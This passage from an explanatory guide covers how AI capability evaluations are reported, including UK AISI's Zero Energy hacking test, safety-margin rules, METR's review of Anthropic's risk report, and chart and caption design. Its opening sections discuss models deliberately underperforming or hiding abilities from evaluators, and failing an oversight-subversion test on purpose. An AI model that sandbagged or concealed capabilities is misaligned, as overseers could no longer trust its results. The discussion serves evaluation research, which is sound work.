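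Fine-tuning is a stronger reply because it changes the model. Testers can train the model on correct solutions and check whether its score jumps. In Mahran's framework, the retrained model is a different agent, so the proof doesn't imply that it will still hide what the original hid. Mahran also discusses published experiments in which elicitation recovered abilities that researchers had locked, or adding random noise to a model's weights exposed deliberate underperformance. Perfect imitation requires a model to know what its evaluator can perceive and never slip. The proof shows that concealment is possible in principle, but these experiments suggest that current models often conceal their abilities badly. A failure after fine-tuning is better evidence of inability than a failure before it, though the training data may have been too poor to bring the ability out.

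Testers can also improve the evaluator, for instance by combining reviewers who notice different things. According to Mahran's argument, an added reviewer or monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that all the others confuse.

No formula gives the size of the elicitation allowance. A developer can estimate it from how much the best later methods added to its first scores for earlier models, but sometimes it has no good basis for doing so. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic considered one test of that model's ability to subvert oversight so under-elicited that it had little confidence in the result, and that it had no replacement test. thezvi advised proceeding as if future models had the ability, because a model that wanted to subvert oversight would have a reason to fail the test.

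Security precautions can also weaken elicitation. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. This was prudent, but attackers have internet access, so scores from the remaining tests need a larger safety margin.

### Zero Energy: from no successes to no failures

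In 2026 UK AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. The network took five months to develop. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released that year would solve it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, of the three OpenAI models then tested, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

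GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) dates GPT-5.6 Sol's release to July, so any safety margin that model's failures had suggested was gone within five months.

The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to a run of successes. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 78%, and 11 in 11 put it above 76%. Twelve failures in a row would have been consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

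Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which each model started on a computer with network access but no login credentials. The model had to recover the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief administrator account in the research department. The network had many standard protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

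Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The models ran without the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.
- Automated protection was active, but no security team watched the network or responded.
- The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.

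The lack of internet access and human help could also have held the models back. Help Net Security reports that a better scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) or a bigger budget could have improved the results. The network was smaller than most companies' and used no cloud services, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

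The result is therefore a lower bound on what AI can do when it starts inside a hardened network and no security team responds. It can't be converted into a probability of breaking into a given company. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, similarly said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

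GPT-6.2 Astra's median run implies a price of about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, the 75-fold margin of 750 million tokens calculated earlier would cost an attacker about $1,700 per task, and the margin that remained with the debugger would cost about $100.

### What partial scores could have shown

A model can improve a great deal while its pass-or-fail result on a long attack stays near zero. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the model has the same probability of succeeding at each, and the attempt ends at the first failure.

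| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 90% |

The average number of completed steps more than doubles from the first row to the second, but a tester who made 12 attempts would probably see no complete success in either case. A model that usually completed five or six steps would have almost no margin left, even if it happened never to finish.

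Tests of separate skills did show that GPT-5.6 Sol was close to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports average success rates on short tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. They scored 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 51% and 52% on evading detection. These scores suggest that the older model already had most of the component skills, though someone who saw only the Zero Energy results might think it was harmless.

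However, they wouldn't have predicted the jump. A rise from 94% to 100% is small, and the test is now saturated. Zero Energy also required research, which short tasks don't measure well. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. If one indispensable step requires such research, a model that has completed every earlier step may still be far from success, or may be one improvement away.

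Partial scores are most useful when the steps are similarly difficult, or when testers record which step stopped each attempt. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the testers estimate each challenge's difficulty in advance, then correct the estimate using models' partial progress. A record of where GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck on Zero Energy, and whether it got further with more tokens, would have been better evidence about the safety margin than the number of failures.

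Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra also illustrate the asymmetry. In September, its testers saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had broken into a hardened network, Zero Energy, in all 11 completed runs. The two findings are compatible because the targets were different and Zero Energy lacked some protections. But the September result would not have justified the claim that the model "cannot attack hardened targets".

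### What the EU Code and company frameworks require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly requires a safety margin. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin that suits the risk and takes account of:

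- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the poor record of similar assessments;
- safeguards that people might circumvent or switch off.

These correspond closely to the allowances above, with two additions. The first is safeguards, which matter when the dangerous level refers to the deployed product rather than the bare model. The second is the record of past assessments. Few developers calculate an allowance for this, though it can be large. UK AISI expected Zero Energy to last through 2026, and according to Thesis9 it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of cyber ability this year. The Code doesn't prescribe a number of points or a formula, so two companies could both comply with very different margins.

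OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its thresholds in words. A model reaches Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity if it can find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI asks testers to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of it that rarely refuses. Testers therefore measure more of the ability directly, which reduces the elicitation allowance, but the framework has no numerical margin.

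OpenAI has treated uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason to act. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. While still testing Astra, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical, given the strong preliminary results. In its November 17 system card, it then rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and UK AISI said the Zero Energy result supported that rating. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar response to biological risk in 2025, when several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that their models would help novices develop weapons. When the margin is zero or less, the right conclusion is that the capability can't be ruled out.

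Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a safety margin in its alert thresholds. The 2025 editions name critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. Early-warning tests use lower alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In the first edition, from 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. An alert threshold is easy to act on, but it works only if its distance from the critical level exceeds the progress made between tests.

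Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for a numerical safety buffer of six times the effective compute, with tests at every fourfold increase. Since version 3.0, in 2026, the policy has relied on argument instead. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its central principles as flexibility and a "strong argument", with a full risk report every three to six months, and objects that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Flexibility helps because a margin measured in training compute would have missed gains from larger token budgets at test time, but it also means outsiders can't check whether a margin has shrunk.

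### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A risk can also be low for reasons other than limited ability, and a report should make clear which reason its rating mainly depends on. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low. It argued that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards are likely to limit most kinds of harm. It also said it could be wrong if the models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed, if capabilities change suddenly with scale, or if models recognise tests more often than it thought.

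METR's best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based that judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

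The review was fairly light, drawing only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed in the process.

How long the rating lasts depends on which argument is right. The rating could still hold for a more capable model if alignment training and monitoring keep the risk low. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the rating depends on a capability margin that every new model reduces. The evidence for that margin is also largely a record of tasks the models failed, which by Mahran's argument can't rule out hidden capabilities unless the models cooperate.

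METR's assessment of a related risk shows how near the limit may be. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold should lie below the dangerous level, but a company that has crossed it has used up the margin it was meant to provide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR also estimated capabilities at Anthropic to be advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a margin that once covered six months between reports would cover three months.

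## Drawing the plot and writing the disclosure

Many readers of a capability report look only at the plot and its caption, so these have to show where the measurements end. Suppose a company tested a customer-service chatbot in conversations of five lengths, with 1,000 conversations at each length, and measured how often the chatbot's last answer was correct.

| Messages | Correct | 95% interval |
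|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 92.5–95.5% |
| 5 | 94% | 92.5–95.5% |
| 10 | 93% | 91.4–94.6% |
| 20 | 92% | 90.3–93.7% |
| 40 | 89% | 87.1–90.9% |

Customers' longest conversations reach 320 messages, and 15% of all conversations have more than 40. The company stopped testing at 40 messages because longer test conversations cost too much to write.

Its draft plot shows a smooth line that ends at the right-hand edge, with a vertical axis from 0% to 100%. The caption is "Our chatbot averages 92% accuracy, however long the conversation." The five scores do average 92%, but the draft makes a real decline look flat and doesn't mention the untested conversations.

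### Where to start the vertical axis

In a plot 10 centimetres tall, the fall from 94% to 89% takes up 5 millimetres if the axis runs from 0% to 100%, and 5 centimetres if it runs from 85% to 95%. Both plots are accurate, but they will probably give readers different impressions.

Cutting the axis does the most harm in a bar chart, because readers compare the lengths of the bars. If the company drew bars that started at 88%, the bar for one message would be six times as tall as the bar for 40, although the score is only about 6% higher. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies of this effect. In them, 83.5% of the participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was cut. The effect persisted after the researchers explained how cut axes mislead. Doctoral students in quantitative subjects were susceptible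 too, though slightly less so than those in the humanities when neither group had been warned.

Cutting off the y-axis makes differences look larger to readers, even when the chart makes the cut obvious. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri found this in online experiments with several kinds of chart, reported in *Truncating the Y-Axis: Threat or Menace?* (2020).

Correll and colleagues nevertheless defend cut axes for some purposes. An axis that starts at zero can hide a difference that matters, and zero isn't always a meaningful starting point. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%. Correll and colleagues advise designers to decide first how large a difference would matter to the reader. Witt (2019), in *Graph construction*, found that readers judged the size of effects most accurately when the axis covered one to two standard deviations, and less accurately when it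 barely contained the data or showed the full range from 0 to 100. For pass-or-fail results near 92%, one standard deviation is 27 points, so an axis of 1.5 standard deviations would run from about 60% to 100%. Witt's rule comes from fields that measure effects in standard deviations, and it may not suit a buyer who needs at least 90% accuracy. A horizontal line at 90% would serve that buyer better.

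When scores are close to 100%, the company can avoid much of the dispute by plotting error rates instead. The chatbot's error rate rises from 6% to 11%, an increase that is easy to see on an axis that starts at zero and ends at 15%.

### Linear or logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 20 messages is the same as from 20 to 40. This suits token budgets and task lengths, which can vary by a factor of a thousand or more. It also turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, but many readers misinterpret logarithmic scales.

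For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, who encounter such graphs in their work. They received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On their overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted graphs correctly when both axes were linear, compared with 56% when both were logarithmic.

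The general public has similar trouble. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,000 US residents a graph of COVID-19 deaths and asked in which of two periods more people had died. When the scale was linear, 84% answered correctly, but only 41% did when it was logarithmic. The scale also affected participants' worry and policy preferences. However, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement, so misreading a graph doesn't always change which policies people support.

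Another disadvantage of a logarithmic horizontal axis is that it makes the untested range look small. If the chatbot's axis runs from 1 to 320 messages, the tested range fills 12% of a linear axis but 64% of a logarithmic one. The company can still use a logarithmic axis, since a linear one would crowd the short lengths together, but it should label the ticks with actual numbers of messages and write "15% of conversations" across the untested part.

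When plotting growth over time, it is easy to show the same data on both logarithmic and linear scales. A time horizon that doubles every few months looks like steady progress on a logarithmic axis and a sudden take-off on a linear one. Readers who see both plots can tell that the apparent take-off comes from the scale, and that the absolute gains are still growing.

### Marking where the measurements end

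The company should extend the horizontal axis to 320 messages, even though this leaves part of the plot empty. A vertical line at 40, labeled "longest tested", and light shading beyond it would mark the untested lengths. If the axis stopped at 40, nothing in the plot would prompt readers to ask about longer conversations.

Inside the tested range, the plot should show the five measured points with their intervals. A smooth line without points suggests that the company measured everywhere, and it can hide a threshold between two points, as in the summariser described earlier. Intervals help readers judge whether a change is real. The fall of 3 points between 20 and 40 messages has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so it is probably more than noise. With 100 conversations at each length, the margin would be about 8 points, and the same fall could easily be noise. The caption has to state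 what the bars represent, since a bar of one standard error is only about half as long as a 95% interval.

If the company draws an extrapolation, it should use a dashed line in a lighter colour, and preferably more than one such line. A straight line fitted to all five points against the logarithm of length predicts 88% at 320 messages. If the score keeps losing 3 points with each doubling, as it did between 20 and 40 messages, the prediction is 80%. But that loss was triple the 1 point lost between 10 and 20 messages, and if it keeps tripling, the score would be 53% at only 160 messages. A single dashed line would hide these differences, and so would a shaded band around one fitted line, because such a band usually assumes that the formula is right. When the predictions differ this much, the company would do better to test at 80 messages than to refine the drawing.

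Some results are only bounds, and an ordinary dot misrepresents them. When a model is too capable for a test to measure reliably, as METR finds above 16 hours, the plot can show an upward arrow from the lower bound. When 1,000 tests produce no failures, it can show a downward arrow from the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 0.3%. This matters especially on a logarithmic axis, which can't show zero, so plotting software may silently drop a result with no failures.

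### The GPT-5 launch chart

Careful choices of scale don't help if the bars don't match the numbers. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, transcribed the labels as 52.8% for GPT-5 without "thinking" (reasoning before it answers), 74.9% for GPT-5 with thinking, and 69.1% and 30.8% for the older models o3 and GPT-4o.

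FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that in one chart from the presentation, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. In another chart, about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. No choice of axis can explain this, because a larger number always gets a taller bar on a linear or logarithmic scale, whether truncated or not.

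It was a drawing error. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed it on people working late and being very tired. OpenAI corrected the chart quickly, and its *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gave the score of 74.9% in the text. But the error reversed a comparison that some customers needed. The bars showed GPT-5 without thinking ahead of o3, when it had scored 16.3 points lower. Drawing the bars directly from the data file, then asking someone who hasn't seen the numbers to read them off the finished plot, would catch most such mistakes.

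Even with correct bars, the GPT-5 launch chart would have left out the fixed conditions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI of testing choices that developers rarely disclose. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, while its lead over o3 in the launch chart was 5.8 points. Readers therefore need to know whether both models used the same scaffold before attributing the difference to the models.

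The set of problems run can also affect the score. OpenAI could run o3 on only 477 of the test's 500 problems because of what it called infrastructure challenges. Its 69.1% score would have dropped to 65.9% if it had failed all 23 missing problems, or risen to 70.5% if it had solved them all. A footnote with "477 of 500 problems" lets readers work out this range.

### What a slope means when the score has no natural unit

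Even a perfectly drawn curve can mislead readers about how fast AI is improving. On most benchmarks, a model's score is the share of tasks it completes. The designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so the shape of the curve depends on the tasks as much as on the models.

Suppose four models appear a year apart, and each is one level more capable than the last. A model solves every task up to its own level and none above it. Test A has 60 tasks at level 1, 20 at level 2, and 10 each at levels 3 and 4. Test B has 10 tasks each at levels 1 and 2, 20 at level 3, and 60 at level 4.

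| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Year 3 | 90% | 40% |
| Year 4 | 100% | 100% |

The models improved by one level every year, but progress seems to slow down on test A and speed up on test B. Both tests put the models in the right order, but neither can show whether progress is speeding up or whether a model that scores 50% is halfway to mastering the subject. With real models, even the order can depend on the test, because one model may solve more of the hard problems and fewer of the easy ones than another.

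A sudden jump is also hard to interpret. If a model solves 60 more problems than its predecessor on a test of 300, it may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that those 60 problems require. Readers can tell only by looking at which additional problems it solved.

Some measures have more natural units, such as the time a person would need, the money an agent earns, or how much faster people work with AI than without. Doubling one of these means something outside the test. These measures still depend on the choice of tasks, as the disputes over METR's time horizons show, and they usually cost more to collect.

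Combining many benchmarks into one index might cancel out some of the distortions. But benchmarks aren't independent, because designers tend to write tasks that separate the models available at the time. Twenty benchmarks may therefore carry much less information than 20 independent tests. It is also harder to tell what an index measures than what a single benchmark measures.

A slope can still help predict scores on the same tasks. If an agent gains 3 points when its token budget doubles from 5 million to 10 million, that gain is useful evidence about its score at 20 million. But it is a mistake to treat those points as units of ability and compare them with 3 points elsewhere on the scale or on another test. A safer caption for a plot of scores over time would name the tasks that became solvable and leave out words such as "accelerating" or "plateau".

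### Which benchmarks a company shows

Companies also choose which plots to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), were widely used. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison.

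The percentages alone don't prove selective reporting. The releases included models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and these need different tests. The researchers also left out model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release, so a score missing from an announcement may have appeared there. Whatever the reason, a buyer who relies on announcements will often find no common test for two models.

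A developer can make its model appear better than an equally good one by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose chance alone decides which of the two models is ahead on each of 20 benchmarks. The developer's model has an 87% probability of leading on at least eight, and the developer can then publish only eight where its model leads. If the developer had to name eight benchmarks in advance, the probability of leading on all of them would be 1 in 256. A report should therefore state how many benchmarks the developer ran and how the developer chose which ones to show.

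The choice of settings can have the same effect, as in the dispute over Grok 3's votes. Chan gives an example from 2024 in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o reported 88.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other models in the comparison were tested without that request, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way. The caption disclosed GPT-4o's method but didn't make clear that the other models were tested differently. Chan adds that exaggerated claims aren't necessarily deliberate, and that the specific claims in such posts are almost always correct even when the headline misleads.

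Cost curves can mislead too. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with graphs of score against price. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the most extreme graph came first and included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its maximum, most expensive setting. In most of the graphs, the best scores were similar, and OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. The price advantage may well be real, but one very expensive point can dominate how readers see a rival that most customers would run at a lower setting. Plotting every model at all its settings would let readers compare them at the same price or the same score.

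### What STREAM and EvalCards ask for

Two proposed standards list what a report should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the link between test and threat, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and full credit for also meeting its further requirements. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report can score well even if the model is dangerous or the test is poor.

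Several criteria concern the tested range. A report has to give the number of questions and, if the testers used only part of a test, explain how they chose the questions. It has to describe the prompts, tools and sampling method, and for full credit, the limits on tokens and time. It also has to give uncertainty intervals and the number of runs. It should include results under other important conditions or state that nobody tested them, and predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months.

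*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format for general-purpose models, based on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems. A card lists the kinds of input and output and the languages tested, along with each benchmark's metric and prompting method. It also has fields for safety results and outside risk assessments. The separate entry for languages is valuable because developers often report the languages a model was built for instead of those it was tested on. The release post for Qwen3-4B-Base mentioned training in 119 languages but didn't clearly identify which were tested. Dhar and colleagues examined the benchmarks and found 63 tested languages.

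The table compares the two standards on information about range.

| Information | STREAM | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting method | yes | yes |
| Languages tested | no | yes |
| Token and time limits | for full credit | no |
| Intervals and number of runs | yes | no |
| Results under other conditions | yes, or a statement that there are none | alternative prompts only |
| Whether the score was still rising at the limit | no | no |
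| Why testing stopped there | no | no |
| How much expected use lies beyond | no | no |

A report could therefore satisfy every STREAM criterion and still leave readers unable to tell whether ten times the token budget would change the result. In an invented results table from one of STREAM's own model answers, a score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the testers extend the resource limit and also switch from the average of five runs to the best of five. Readers can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the larger limit, which the testers could have shown by changing one condition at a time.

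A developer can fill the gap in either format with one entry, such as "Largest budget tested: 10 million tokens, chosen for cost. Change over the last doubling: +3 points. Some customers use up to 50 million."

Scores are known for only a small sample of reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. For each of eight of the 23 criteria compared, at least one report met the criterion in full. For another eight, at least one report met the criterion in part, but none did in full. No report even partly met the other seven, which included example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion.

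Results for individual tests were worse than this combined record. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best single-test results were 11 of 23 for the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. The reviewers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could judge some criteria differently. They picked reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and they thought reporting was improving over time.

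One of their cases shows why a missing detail can matter more than a low total. On a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no change. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers ran their harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The tie may have come from a ceiling in the easier version. The o3 report named the version it used, but the designers published their recommended method only afterwards, so OpenAI couldn't have warned readers about the deviation at the time.

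### Details that developers withhold

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave details out of a disclosure. A sample question about a pathogen could help someone build a weapon, and a full description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker get past them too. Some elicitation methods are also commercially valuable.

Redaction can make some details safe to publish. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the pathogen's name removed, which still shows readers the kind of task and its difficulty. For details that redaction can't make safe, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The omission then doesn't count against the report under STREAM.

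Such a statement only partly solves the problem. Readers have to trust the competence and independence of the outside body, which can vouch only for what it saw. They also need to know what it checked, so "The institute reviewed our methods" is much weaker than "The institute confirmed that we tested up to 10 million tokens and that the score had levelled off." Withheld evidence can also be less reassuring than the public part, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

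Outside evaluators can also publish their own results, which gives readers an account that doesn't depend on what the developer chose to highlight. In one assessment, the biosecurity group SecureBio stated which of two pre-release versions it had tested, which thinking setting it had used, and how many question-and-answer tests it had run.

Disclosing the tested range is seldom hazardous. A developer can state the largest budget, the number of attempts and the direction of the curve without revealing any test questions. There are exceptions. An attacker who reads "still rising steeply at 10 million tokens" learns that spending more money would help. But a determined attacker could discover this by spending the money, whereas readers who rely on the report for a safety decision usually can't repeat the test.

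### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

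New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law specifies how to draw a curve or requires a developer to state where its tests stopped. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company might break this rule if it knew a dangerous ability rose sharply just beyond the plotted budget and presented the plot as complete. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that never tested beyond that budget.

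Consumer law already covers claims about everyday products. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

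An editor who checked 200 general texts would expect four errors at the advertised 98% accuracy but get about 94 at 53%. Even if the 98% had held for academic writing, customers were buying the tool for other kinds of text. The order, which the FTC made final that August, forbids Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. The case shows that advertising a percentage without a stated range can lead to legal trouble when the seller can't support the number, though it doesn't establish that every curve needs a stated range.

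### Rewriting a caption

The draft caption for the chatbot plot was "Our chatbot averages 92% accuracy, however long the conversation." "However long" extends the result to conversations of 320 messages, but the longest ones tested had 40. The average also gives each tested length equal weight, although some lengths are more common among customers than others.

Suppose the chatbot's accuracy, weighted by actual use, is 93% in conversations of up to 40 messages, which make up 85% of all conversations. Its overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 79%, if it failed in every longer conversation, to 94%, if it never failed in one. The company can't narrow this range from the test results without an assumption about longer conversations, so it shouldn't publish a single overall figure.

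A better caption would be:

"The plot shows the share of conversations in which the chatbot's last answer was correct. Points show the five lengths we tested, with 1,000 English conversations each, and bars show 95% intervals. We used one prompt wording and an automatic judge. Accuracy was 94% at one message and 89% at 40, the longest length we tested, where it was still falling. We stopped there because longer test conversations cost too much to write. About 15% of customers' conversations are longer than 40 messages, up to 320, and we do not know how accurate the chatbot is in them."

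This is much longer than the original, and an advertisement may have room for only one sentence. The company could then write "94% correct at one message, 89% at 40; longer conversations not tested." That version drops the method but keeps the tested limit and the direction of the curve, which readers need to avoid the worst mistake.

Companies sometimes publish such warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* says that one set of safety tests consists of deliberately difficult cases and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Without that note, readers could mistake those rates for the model's everyday failure rate.

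### Questions for judging someone else's report

1. What did the testers vary? If the answer is "nothing", the report gives one point on a curve, however many questions the test contained.
2. What did they hold constant? Look for the prompt, language, tools, token limit, number of attempts and model version, and check that rival systems had the same.
3. Where did they stop, and why? Running out of money or test questions is a common reason. A stop just before a known weakness is a warning sign.
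4. What was the curve doing there? A score that is still rising is a lower bound on ability. One that has just begun to fall may fall much further.
5. What use lies beyond? Compare the last tested value with your own longest documents, largest budgets and most determined attackers. If the report doesn't cover them, ask for a test that does, or run a small one yourself.
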